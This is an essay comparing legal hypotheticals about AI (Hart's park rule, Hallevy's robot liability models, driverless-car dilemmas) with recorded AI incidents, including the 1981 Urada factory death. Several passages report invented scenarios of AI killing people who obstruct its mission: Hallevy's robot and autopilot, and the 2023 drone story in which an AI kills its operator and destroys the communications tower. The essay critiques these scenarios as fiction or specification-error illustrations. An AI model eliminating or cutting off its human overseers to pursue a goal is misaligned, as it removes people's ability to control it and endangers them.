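# Hypothetical cases about AI in legal scholarship, compared with recorded AI failures

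## How lawyers use hypothetical cases and how AI failures are recorded

Legal scholars who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often test a rule or a judgement on hypothetical cases, which are invented or simplified sets of facts. For example, a driverless car has to choose whom to hit, a robot commits a crime, or a doctor overrides a machine and the patient dies. Separately, a few organisations have kept public databases of AI incidents, mostly since 2020. These incidents are events in which an AI system had a part in alleged harm or near harm, and the organisations find them mainly in news reports.

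Some critics argue that hypothetical cases draw attention away from the ordinary ways AI fails. Defenders reply that the cases are meant to test legal rules, not to predict failures. To judge between them, readers need to know what hypothetical cases are for and how real events come to be recorded in databases, because neither the cases nor the database entries give a straightforward picture of how AI fails.

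### A rule, a park and a vehicle

The most famous hypothetical in the common law comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning, where nobody doubts that the rule applies, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where somebody has to decide whether it applies because the word's meaning doesn't settle the question.

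Hart keeps the rule and the park the same and changes only the object someone wants to bring in. If a reader reaches different verdicts on the car and the roller skates, some difference between the two objects must explain why. Hart then uses the same list to criticize a kind of bad judging, in which a judge thinks of an ordinary car, picks out three of its features (it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, it moves under its own power) and treats them as the definition of a vehicle. That judge has to ban a child's electric car and allow bicycles, whatever the town wanted the rule to do.

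Lon Fuller, Hart's American opponent in the debate, changed a different feature. He imagined that some patriots wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that this example attacked the part of Hart's picture that looked safest. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it ought to sit in the core, but Fuller thought it far from clear that the rule should keep it out. He concluded that nobody can apply a rule without understanding its purpose. Later writers added more variations, and *No Vehicles in the Park* (Schlag, 1999) lists an ambulance, a stroller and a wheelchair among them. In Richard Fallon's version of the ambulance case, which a law professor discusses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No ambulances in the park?*, someone inside the park has a heart attack and the ambulance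 is waiting at the gate. The ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but obeying the rule would keep it from reaching the patient.

Fuller's truck memorial is a useful example even if nobody plans to build one, because a single counterexample, however rare, refutes the claim that ordinary meaning settles every core case. The main defence of hypothetical cases is that they are meant for judging rules, not for forecasting events. For the same reason, Fuller's example does not show how often such cases will arise.

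Schauer also defends hypothetical cases by arguing that Hart used his to correct a distortion that came from real ones. Hart was criticising the legal realists, American scholars who stressed how much judges decide for themselves. He thought they had spent too long on difficult appeals. People seldom litigate easy questions, so court reports over-represent hard ones. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, saw this too, and compared the place of litigated cases among disputes to that of "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" in normal life. The driver of an ordinary car who turns back at the park gate never ends up in court, so Hart had to imagine that case.

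Recorded AI failures are also a selected sample, consisting of what journalists found worth reporting, so they are not automatically better evidence than hypothetical cases. Hypothetical cases can also be based on real ones. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took the park rule from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case about whether a stolen aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a federal statute.

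### The same method applied to AI

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) is a recent example of the technique. Foreseeability is the legal idea that people are responsible for harm they should have expected. Rane's paradox is that ordinary people cannot foresee how an AI system will go wrong, because they assume it has a human-like understanding, while the companies that could find out by testing have little incentive to do so. Rane proposes that courts presume, unless someone brings evidence to the contrary, that AI behaves less predictably than people do and that nobody should use it where its decisions carry a significant possibility of harm to humans. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing its tests, for instance, or by showing that independent testers had tried the system on the full range of its real uses.

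Rane then applies this scheme to two stylised cases. In Case A, a self-driving car runs over and kills a pedestrian. Rane connects it to real litigation against Uber and Tesla, and treats the precise cause of the Uber crash as unclear. The system may never have learned that jaywalkers exist, or it may have learned about jaywalkers in general but never encountered a red-headed one. Rane offers no evidence that hair colour played a part, and the argument doesn't depend on it. The red hair, like the roller skates, tests whether a company can escape liability by describing the flaw so narrowly that nobody could have predicted it. Under Rane's presumptions, the company could not easily do so, and to shift some of the blame to the pedestrian, it would have to show that it had given enough warning that the car was driving itself.

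Case B is a hiring tool that has learned never to pick student athletes, redheads or applicants from a particular zip code. The law protects none of these groups, so on Rane's account the maker has no duty to test for such biases and the rejected applicants have no ground to sue. It would be hard to show this gap with a tool biased against women, since existing law already covers that bias.

Rane also calls this combination of biases "believable", which begins to treat the case as a forecast rather than a test. The combination may well be believable, but an invented tool cannot show how often real tools behave that way, so answering that question requires records.

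The slide is common enough that some defenders of thought experiments warn against it. Robin Hill (2020), a computer scientist, wrote in *Communications of the ACM* about the trolley problem, the best-known dilemma case (a hypothetical in which every available choice causes serious harm and the outcomes are known in advance). Hill argues that such cases exist to teach, provoke and expose contradictions, and that people who try to solve them have misunderstood them. Edmond Awad and colleagues, whom Hill quotes, surveyed the public about driverless-car dilemmas. They kept their scenarios simple because they could not easily have separated the effects of the many factors in a realistic crash. That is a good reason to leave factors out, but it also means an engineer can learn rather little from the answers about a crash in which all those factors are present.

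### From a news story to a numbered incident

Hart wrote that "fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded". After a real failure, somebody has to label and organize the facts, which the writer of a hypothetical case does in advance.

A human editor usually reviews submissions to the AI Incident Database. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) presented the database as a collective memory for an industry that kept repeating its mistakes. It was modeled on aviation's accident records and the numbered list of known software vulnerabilities that security engineers share. Aviation's database draws on flight logs and expert investigations, whereas McGregor's began with articles from the popular, trade and academic press.

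An entry in the AI Incident Database starts when someone submits a link to a source, which the database calls a report. The database encourages people to submit when in doubt. An editor then asks five questions, which are set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). Was there a specific event? Is there an identifiable AI system? Did the system help cause the event, so that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it? Was there harm, or a credible near harm? Is the evidence adequate? Thought experiments and forecasts fail the first question, and the guide presumptively excludes them.

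If the event passes, the editor looks for an existing record of it. Editors still did this matching by hand when *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) proposed software to help. Its example is an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where a machine punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one news headline, 54 workers were treated, and according to another, 24 were sent to hospital, but both reports are filed under a single incident. The machine is a "warehouse robot" in the incident's title but only "an automated machine" in one of the two reports. For a new event, the editor creates a numbered incident, writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in a date, the developer, the organisation that used the system, the people harmed and the system itself.

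Labels are the last and weakest part of an incident record. Outside groups supply three sets of labels and are responsible for them, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*. One classifies harms and sectors, another covers the system's goal, technology and technical failure, and the third records whether a human or an AI was responsible and whether anyone intended the result. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that nearly all records have the basic fields but most lack these optional labels. MIT runs a tracker in which a language model reads the reports and suggests possible causes.

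The cause of a failure is what one would want to compare with a hypothetical, but it is often the least certain part of the record. A reporter can count the people in hospital more easily than examine the training data. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable.

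The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly the whole process. Its monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models discard unrelated events, sort the rest into incidents and hazards, and write the titles, summaries and labels. If most of the articles about an event indicate a different category, the monitor reclassifies it. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as separate events. The AI Incident Database normally groups a lawsuit filed two years after a crash with the original incident, so counts from the two sources may not be comparable.

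### Where an incident ends and a hazard begins

The two organisations also define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged harm, or a near harm, to people, property or the environment. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which contains the OECD's definitions, requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so.

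This matters most for near misses. Perset and Aranda class them as hazards, while the AI Incident Database counts them as incidents if something outside the system prevented the harm. The database would count a case in which a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not one in which the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. It has a separate category, the "issue", for dangers without any event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, trace this category to a backlog of submissions that did not meet the criteria for an incident.

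Applied to the same facts, the definitions come out roughly like this:

| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| An automated car injures a cyclist | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) |
| Researchers show that a type of model is open to an attack nobody has yet carried out | Issue | Hazard, if harm is plausible |
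| A company infringes copyright by training a model on protected works | Usually outside its scope | Incident |

The OECD's definition requires actual harm, but its monitor relies on press reports that the OECD does not independently verify, so whether a definition includes the word "alleged" makes less difference than one might expect.

### Kinds of failure

Neither definition explains why something went wrong. Explaining that requires the idea of a failure mode, which is the particular way a system, or the organisation around it, departs from what people intended.

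A specification error occurs when a system works as specified but the specification is wrong, as when a hospital wants to find its sickest patients but has a program rank them by expected cost. Drift is a loss of performance over time because the data, users or setting have changed, as when a fraud detector trained on purchases in shops starts to block honest customers who now buy online. Misuse is harm caused by a person who uses a working system for a harmful purpose, as in the $25.6 million scam that opens *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

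Systemic failure is harder to define. The harm arises from how technology, staff, incentives and oversight interact, without a single decisive choice. The Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes are a plausible example, and McGregor used them to show how people can disagree about how much human and technical factors each contributed to an event. These categories overlap. For example, a drifting system that nobody is assigned to check belongs in two of them.

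Hypothetical cases also tend to leave out systemic failures, because they need to be built from a few facts and usually a single decision. Comparing an invented case with a recorded failure therefore raises two questions: which legal question the hypothetical makes clear, and which causes it omits. Rane's Case A makes it clear that the law must decide whether a company can plead ignorance of a flaw that testing would have revealed. It mentions a car and a dead pedestrian, but not the car's speed, the street lighting or whether anyone was in the driver's seat.

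## A factory death retold as a robot's decision to kill

Rane's Case A is openly stylised. By contrast, *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), by Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, opens with a case that is presented as history but is partly invented. In Hallevy's account, an "artificial-intelligence robot" in a Japanese motorcycle factory mistook a 37-year-old employee for a threat to its mission in 1981. It "calculated that the most efficient way to eliminate this threat" was to push him into the machine next to it. The robot did so with its hydraulic arm, killing him instantly, and then went back to work. "Unfortunately, this is not science fiction," Hallevy writes, and asks who should be liable for the killing.

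A robot did kill the worker, Kenji Urada. But the Japanese and American safety researchers who wrote about the accident do not mention a threat, a mission or a calculation.

### What happened at the Akashi plant

Urada was a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi. On 4 July 1981 he went to check a malfunctioning robot behind a safety fence. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it, so the power stayed on. The arm moved and pinned him against a neighbouring machine, and his co-workers did not know how to stop the robot. The public heard about the death only in December, after the regional labour standards bureau finished its investigation. The bureau concluded that the workers were not familiar enough with the machines and that the machines needed more regulation.

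Accounts differ on why the arm moved. Zyga (2009), in *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws*, writes that Urada was in a hurry and failed to turn the robot off completely. According to IFLScience's *The first person ever killed by a robot died 45 years ago*, he reportedly switched it on by accident after leaping the fence. In *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots"), a Japanese government-funded study, Fujimori writes that Urada was servicing equipment beside the robot when the arm pressed into his back and ruptured his organs. Fujimori treats the death as typical of a larger group of cases, which on this account can occur without anyone pressing the wrong button. In these cases, a worker steps into a robot's range to deal with a fault and the robot suddenly resumes its normal cycle.

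It is hard to tell which official case descriptions are about Urada. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) lists four deaths in Japan without naming the victims. The first victim, a repairman who climbed a safety fence and ended up in a grinding machine, is almost certainly Urada. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a report from the Japanese labour ministry's safety institute, describes a worker who found a fault in a machine tool linked to a robot. He switched off the link, adjusted the tool by hand and switched the link back on. The robot's arm, which was behind him, shot out to its full length and crushed him against the tool. He could be Urada, but he could equally be another man on the 1986 list, who reactivated a robot before he was clear of it.

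Kawaguchi and colleagues also explain how a motionless robot can start without anyone meaning to start it. A robot may have stopped because someone hit the emergency button, or because its program is waiting for a signal, such as confirmation that the next part has arrived. In the second case it looks switched off but is still in automatic mode, and it moves as soon as the signal comes. One man in the report climbed onto a conveyor to remove a badly machined part while the robot stood still. Lifting the part apparently tripped a switch, and the arm pinned him from behind.

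None of this requires the robot to detect a person, and most robots of the time probably couldn't. Kawaguchi and colleagues called for more research on sensors that detect someone entering the danger zone, and hoped that future robots would respond safely when a person came near. Four years later, according to Sanderson and colleagues, American safety officials were still sponsoring development of such a sensor system. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes most industrial robots as fairly simple arms that strictly execute programmed movements, whatever is in the way. If the Akashi robot was typical of its time, its inability to detect people contributed to Urada's death, and Hallevy's version gives it that ability.

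A 1984 death in Michigan shows how a robot following a simple program can appear determined. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* describes an experienced die-casting operator whom co-workers found pinned between the back of a robot and a steel pole installed to restrict unwanted arm movements. Sanderson and colleagues explain that the robot had stalled but kept pressing on his chest because it was still being driven along its programmed path. They suggest software that reverses the arm when it meets an obstruction. They also note that the operator had nicknamed the robot "Robby", and worry that workers who see robots as more than machines may pay less attention to safety.

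Sources disagree about whether the workers were to blame. In 1985 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, cited the 1981 death and attributed most robot mishaps to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. But in a small survey of 18 near misses, Kawaguchi and colleagues attributed about half to faults in the robots themselves. They also cite a survey in which 28.7% of robots averaged less than 100 hours between failures. At one car factory, robot arms sometimes swung out or shot upwards when someone switched the power on or off.

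Urada's death is best described as a systemic failure. He climbed the fence, but a man in a hurry could climb it, his colleagues could not stop the machine, and Japan had no rules specifically for industrial robots. According to Fujimori, a ministry survey then found six robot injuries in 1981, including Urada's, five of them from contact with the arm. In 1983 the government required employers to fence off robots or take equivalent precautions, to stop them for repairs where possible, and to give special training to people who program or inspect them. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that robot accidents in Japan still happened most often when people entered the working area for maintenance and inspection.

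### Hallevy's three models, applied to both versions

A crime normally requires a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and, at the same time, a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), such as knowledge or intention. In Hallevy's example, a spider can act but cannot form a criminal intention, so it commits no crime. Each of the three models is a way of finding both elements when an AI system performs the physical act.

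The first is perpetration through another. *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, 2022) explains it with two of Hallevy's cases. In one, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn the building down at night. In the other, a householder orders a servant robot to assault intruders. The law treats the robot as an "innocent agent", like a small child whom an adult sends to steal, or as a tool, like a burglar's screwdriver. The crime combines the robot's act with the human's intention. Nobody could be convicted of killing Urada under this model, on either version of the facts, because no human wanted him dead.

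The natural and probable consequence model covers people who did not plan an offence but should have foreseen it. Anglo-American courts have applied the idea to accomplices, so someone who joins a robbery may be liable for a killing that was a likely result of it. Hallevy extends it to programmers and users who are closely involved with an AI system. They can be liable for negligence if a reasonable person in their place would have foreseen the offence and if negligence is sufficient for that offence. If they were already using the system to commit one crime, they can also be liable for the unplanned one.

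Hallevy's example is an autopilot programmed to protect its mission. The human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back. The software treats this as a threat to the mission and kills the pilot, perhaps by cutting off the air supply or firing the ejection seat. The 1981 story has the same plot, in which a machine kills a person who is in the way of its mission. The hypothetical may have influenced how the 1981 death was retold, though the resemblance doesn't prove it.

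Under this model, the two versions lead to different investigations. If the robot classified Urada as a threat, a court would ask who built a factory machine that could classify people as threats and remove them, and how they had tested it. The natural defendants would be the programmers. On the recorded facts, the program may have worked exactly as written, and a court would instead ask who knew that repairmen climbed the fence, who had trained them, and why the arm could start while a man stood in front of it. The natural defendants would then be the employer and perhaps the robot's manufacturer.

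Even then, it would be arguable whether the death was foreseeable. Japan's general machine rules already covered stopping machines for repairs, but Kawaguchi and colleagues complained that companies did not publish their robot accidents, so a manager at one plant might not have known what had happened at another. This resembles Rane's worry that companies have little incentive to discover dangers, except that these companies, decades earlier, had discovered the dangers and kept quiet.

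Direct liability is the controversial model, because under it the AI system itself commits the crime. Hallevy argues that the physical element is easy to satisfy. If a robot moves its hydraulic arm and hits someone, that can count as the act in an assault. For the mental element, he treats knowledge as taking in facts through the senses and understanding them, which he thinks an AI system can do with cameras, microphones and software. He treats intention as having an aim, which he thinks a system can also have. Most offences do not require hatred or any other emotion. The machine would be liable in addition to the humans involved, not in place of them.

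In Hallevy's telling, the robot meets nearly all of these requirements. It perceived the worker, judged him a threat and pushed him to get rid of him. One could still argue for a defence, since the robot was mistaken about the threat, but there is a case to answer. The recorded facts show only that the robot's arm moved. That meets Hallevy's test for an act but fails his test for a guilty mind, because nothing suggests that the robot held any information about Urada. By Hallevy's own standard, the real robot belongs with the spider. His retelling adds the mental element that direct liability requires.

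Courts have dealt with a robot death without considering what the robot knew. A robot at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams in January 1979, before the death of Urada, whom many accounts wrongly call the first victim. Williams's family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, including a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. The case was civil, so it did not test Hallevy's theory, but it did decide who should pay. *Forms of Robot Liability* says more generally that civil and even criminal liability for humans can be enough where inadequate programming or testing caused a malfunction, if the person responsible can be identified.

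### How the story spread

People were embellishing robot accidents long before 2010. *Beware of robots!*, a newspaper article from June 1982, repeated a London report that a robot in a Japanese car factory had gone berserk and killed a man. That claim is weaker than the later one that a robot calculated the most efficient way to eliminate a threat.

That detail probably originated with Hallevy. A note in the Turkish translation of Hallevy's article credits a 2009 paper by the robotics researchers Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, apparently for the facts of the 1981 death. Weng's publications page lists Zyga's article of the same year, which mentions the restricted zone and the robot left partly on, but no threat. Zyga also writes of a "powerful hydraulic arm" and "adjacent machinery", wording close enough to Hallevy's to suggest a common source. Hallevy's opening includes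 the arm and the machinery but omits the restricted zone and the maintenance job. It describes the man, who had gone in to repair a robot, as an employee whom a robot was "working near".

After that, people could copy the story without consulting an accident report. The blog Bakadesuyo reproduced the passage word for word. Larry Alton's *Robots can kill, but can they murder?* (VentureBeat, 2017) restored Urada's name but kept the invented claim that the robot, "for some reason", identified him as a threat. The AI Incident Database files a copy of Alton's article under a different death, that of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015. The article mentions Urada only in passing, and an editor who attaches it to one incident is not vouching for everything else in it. Still, anyone who searches the database's reports for Urada can find the invented claim among records of real failures.

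Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam go further than Hallevy. They present the story as something research has recorded, then ask who is liable for "this cold blooded, premeditated murder". Three consecutive footnotes lead back to Hallevy, who calls the death only a "killing" in his opening passage. In their critique, they conclude that the three models cannot settle the existing questions about AI and guilt, but they never question the facts of the story. They go on to discuss how one might punish an AI system and whether Nigeria needs new laws, while a reader of the Japanese record would more likely ask about fences and training.

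Careful writers have repeated this version too. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, took the case from Hallevy's 2013 book. They say that the robot was malfunctioning and that Urada had gone to inspect it, then quote Hallevy's claim that the robot decided to eliminate the threat. They conclude that governments should regulate robots using the lessons of workplace safety and aviation. That conclusion fits the real accident better than the quotation does.

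### The drone that killed nobody

In 2023 a similar story spread within days. That May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. When the trainers penalised that, the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to contact it.

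The society published this in its summary of the conference, and news outlets around the world reported it as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The drone story illustrates a specification error well. If the designers reward only destroyed targets, an operator who withholds permission is an obstacle, and forbidding one way around the obstacle leaves the others open. One can follow that reasoning without a simulation. But a real simulation would have been evidence that a particular system, trained in a particular way, had found this solution, and people could have examined how often it did so and under what conditions. The story is a thought experiment,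 so it has no such data and falls outside the AI Incident Database.

Hallevy's autopilot example, from thirteen years earlier, has almost the same plot. Hallevy presented it as something that could happen, so it did not need a retraction.

### Whether the argument needs the story

Hallevy's legal argument rests on definitions and doesn't depend on what happened to Urada, so an openly invented robot would have served just as well, as Fuller's truck did. Criminal law requires an act and a state of mind, and it defines most states of mind by what a person perceives and aims at, not by what the person feels. Hallevy argues that an AI system could perceive and aim in that sense, and so could commit a crime. In the preface to a later book, Hallevy concedes that perhaps no technological system should face criminal liability yet, but holds that "this odd consequence is inevitable" unless the law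 changes its basic definitions.

The story does make the argument seem more urgent. In the abstract of a companion article, *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, Hallevy asks whether AI robots could become dangerous and answers, "Unfortunately, they already are." Industrial robots were dangerous, but a machine that crushes people because it cannot detect them needs better guarding. It is no evidence that courts already faced machines with criminal intentions.

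The story also makes it easy to miss the weakest step in the argument, which is treating data processing as knowledge and following a program as intent. Critics of direct liability doubt both. Readers who believe that a robot really "identified" a threat in 1981 have much less reason to ask whether a machine could do so in the sense the law requires than readers who meet the robot as a hypothetical. That question has become harder to settle as AI agents have learned to plan and work around obstacles, so it deserves its own argument.

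Legal scholars can keep using the case without repeating the error by presenting both versions, labeling each, and varying only the robot's information about the dead man, as Hart varied only the object at the park gate. Hallevy's critics and defenders can then argue about whether that information should decide the verdict.

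## The driverless car that must choose whom to hit

In the most famous hypothetical about AI, a driverless car cannot avoid a crash and has to hit one person or another. Hallevy presented a partly invented robot as history, but nobody claims this case happened. It comes from a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967, about the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer it from a track with five workers to a track with one. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later named it the trolley problem. In the best-known version, a bystander can pull a switch to divert the trolley, and about 90% of people in surveys say they would, according to *Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017).

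In another version there is no switch, and the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people think pushing him is wrong. One person dies and five live in both versions, so something other than the numbers must explain why people judge them differently. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, uses "trolley problem" as the name for that puzzle rather than for any single case. The puzzle also covers a surgeon who could save five patients by taking the organs of a healthy one. Like Hart's list of vehicles, these cases change one feature, the manner of killing, while the number of deaths stays the same.

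The bystander in the trolley problem has seconds to act, but engineers decide long in advance how a driverless car will respond, and their decision covers every car that runs the software. They cannot avoid deciding, since leaving the response unprogrammed is also a choice. Driverless cars therefore changed the question from what one person may do to what rule all cars should follow, which is the kind of question legislatures answer.

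### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put the question to the public through a website in ten languages. In one scenario, a driverless car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Users click on the outcome they prefer, and each session has 13 such choices. About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

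The scenarios varied nine factors. Users chose between humans and pets, more lives and fewer, young and old, women and men, fit and less fit people, high and low social status, pedestrians and passengers, people crossing legally and jaywalkers, and staying on course and swerving. Most scenarios mixed several of these, so the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method for separating the effect of each. For every factor, they calculated how much more likely users were to spare one side than the other, averaged over the other factors. For age the difference was 0.49, so users spared the younger side roughly three times in four. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and young over old. Users also favoured women, athletes and executives, but less strongly.

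Answers differed by region. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in the largely Latin American "Southern" cluster. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

The users chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues reply that the answers agree with independent measures of culture, which suggests they reflect something real but does not make the sample representative. The researchers never proposed that governments simply adopt the results. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, said in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that one reason not to is that some of the public's preferences, such as saving dogs before criminals, are unethical.

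### An option to treat people equally

Users who thought a car should ignore sex or age could not choose that option. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding it with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose between saving men and saving women, and 87.7% chose women. The other group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did. About 80% of this second group chose equal treatment for children and elderly people.

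Awad and colleagues replied that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. The third could have been worded "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which would describe the same policy and probably attract fewer votes. Bigman and Gray had already tried a less favorable wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender. Lawfulness was the exception, since 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

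The reply also reported new data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had adjusted sliders after their 13 choices to show how much each factor should count. The midpoint meant equal treatment, and this was the most common answer for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age or lawfulness. However, each slider started at the researchers' estimate of the user's preference, based on those 13 forced choices, rather than at the midpoint. This may have pulled the answers towards the original result. Both teams' data suggest that few people want sex or status to count when they can choose equal treatment, but how people want age to be treated is still unclear.

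"Equal treatment" also doesn't determine what a car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, prefer the word impartiality, meaning that certain facts about the victims must not influence the choice. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, a rule of always staying on course kills the woman, but not because she is a woman. A random choice gives each of them an equal chance of survival. Both rules are impartial, but they can lead to different deaths. Staying on course was more popular than choosing randomly in their survey, although many earlier papers had assumed that people who want equality want a random choice.

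### The German rules

In 2017, before the Moral Machine results came out, a German government ethics commission issued rules for automated driving. Awad and colleagues described them the following year as the first and only official guidelines of their kind. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, but leaves open whether engineers may program a car to sacrifice a few people to save many. It also prohibits people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing those who do not.

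Awad and colleagues saw a clash between rule 9 and the public's wish to spare children, and warned of a backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child. Bigman and Gray cite the same rule to support their view that people want equal treatment. How far German law departs from public opinion therefore depends partly on which survey one trusts.

In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Section 1e requires such a vehicle to have a system for avoiding accidents and reducing harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. These requirements closely follow the commission's rules and are the clearest case of the dilemma being written into law. Like the commission, the legislators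 did not say whether a car may hit one person to spare several.

That provision is a small part of the law. Much of the rest covers routine operation. It provides for a human supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle remotely, and it requires the vehicle to stop itself safely when it reaches its limits. At least in Germany, addressing the dilemma did not keep legislators from regulating routine operation.

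### How a law changes the moral judgement

A statute may change what people think is right. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, tested this with 952 American adults. They read about a driverless car that swerves to avoid a falling tree and then heads for two cyclists. It can hit and seriously injure both, or swerve again into a ditch and seriously injure its owner, who is sitting in the back. The car's software steers into the ditch. Participants' versions of the story differed only in one sentence about the law.

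| What the story said about the law | Sacrificing the passenger is morally prohibited | Permissible | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars must give priority to their own passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Cars must minimise casualties without favouring passengers | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| The law says nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

Most people probably did not change their minds, but a single invented sentence changed the figure in the "required" column by 14 points. Huang sees a possible feedback loop in which legislators write a rule, the rule makes people approve of it, and their approval then looks like independent support. A survey of Germans today might reflect the influence of the 2021 act as much as the moral views they held before it.

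Huang also asked who bore some moral responsibility for the choice. Of the respondents, who could name several parties, 66% named the company that created Charlie, 43% the lawmakers and 32% the car's owner. Only 11% named Charlie, even though Huang had given the software a human name and written that it "has to decide what to do". The dilemma is well designed because it leaves respondents little to judge except whether the car should protect its passenger or the greater number. The falling tree makes it hard to blame anyone for the danger, and the first swerve blurs the difference between acting and standing by.

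### Whether a car could face the choice

Ryan Calo, a law professor who teaches torts, dismissed the dilemma in Communications of the ACM in 2018, arguing that it requires a car that drives so badly that it must kill someone, yet can instantly weigh a child's life against the lives of three elderly people. In Nyholm's summary, Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with car engineers at Stanford, similarly argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash will also be going too fast to make a meaningful choice about whom to hit. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall argues that if the brakes work, braking hard is always safer than swerving.

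The objection that these cases assume bad driving is the easier one to answer. Casey imagines five teenagers who chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars. Even with superhuman reactions, the car cannot stop in time, but it can swerve violently, which would overturn it and injure its passenger. Smith, in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (2015), would object that a prudent car slows down near parked cars, so such choices seldom arise. But Himmelreich, in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018), concedes that no car going faster than walking pace can be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second, so some collisions will be unavoidable however well cars drive.

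It is harder to explain how the car could judge so well. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, says that a driverless car is likely to use a "partially observed Markov decision process". The car never has complete information about its surroundings, so it estimates what might be around it, picks the action with the best expected reward, observes what happens, updates its estimates and picks again. It never makes a single choice between two known outcomes. To train such a system on dilemmas, engineers would have to run it through hundreds or thousands of them, and they would already need to know the right answers. Smith adds that the car may not know how many people are in the next vehicle, or how badly a given manoeuvre would hurt them.

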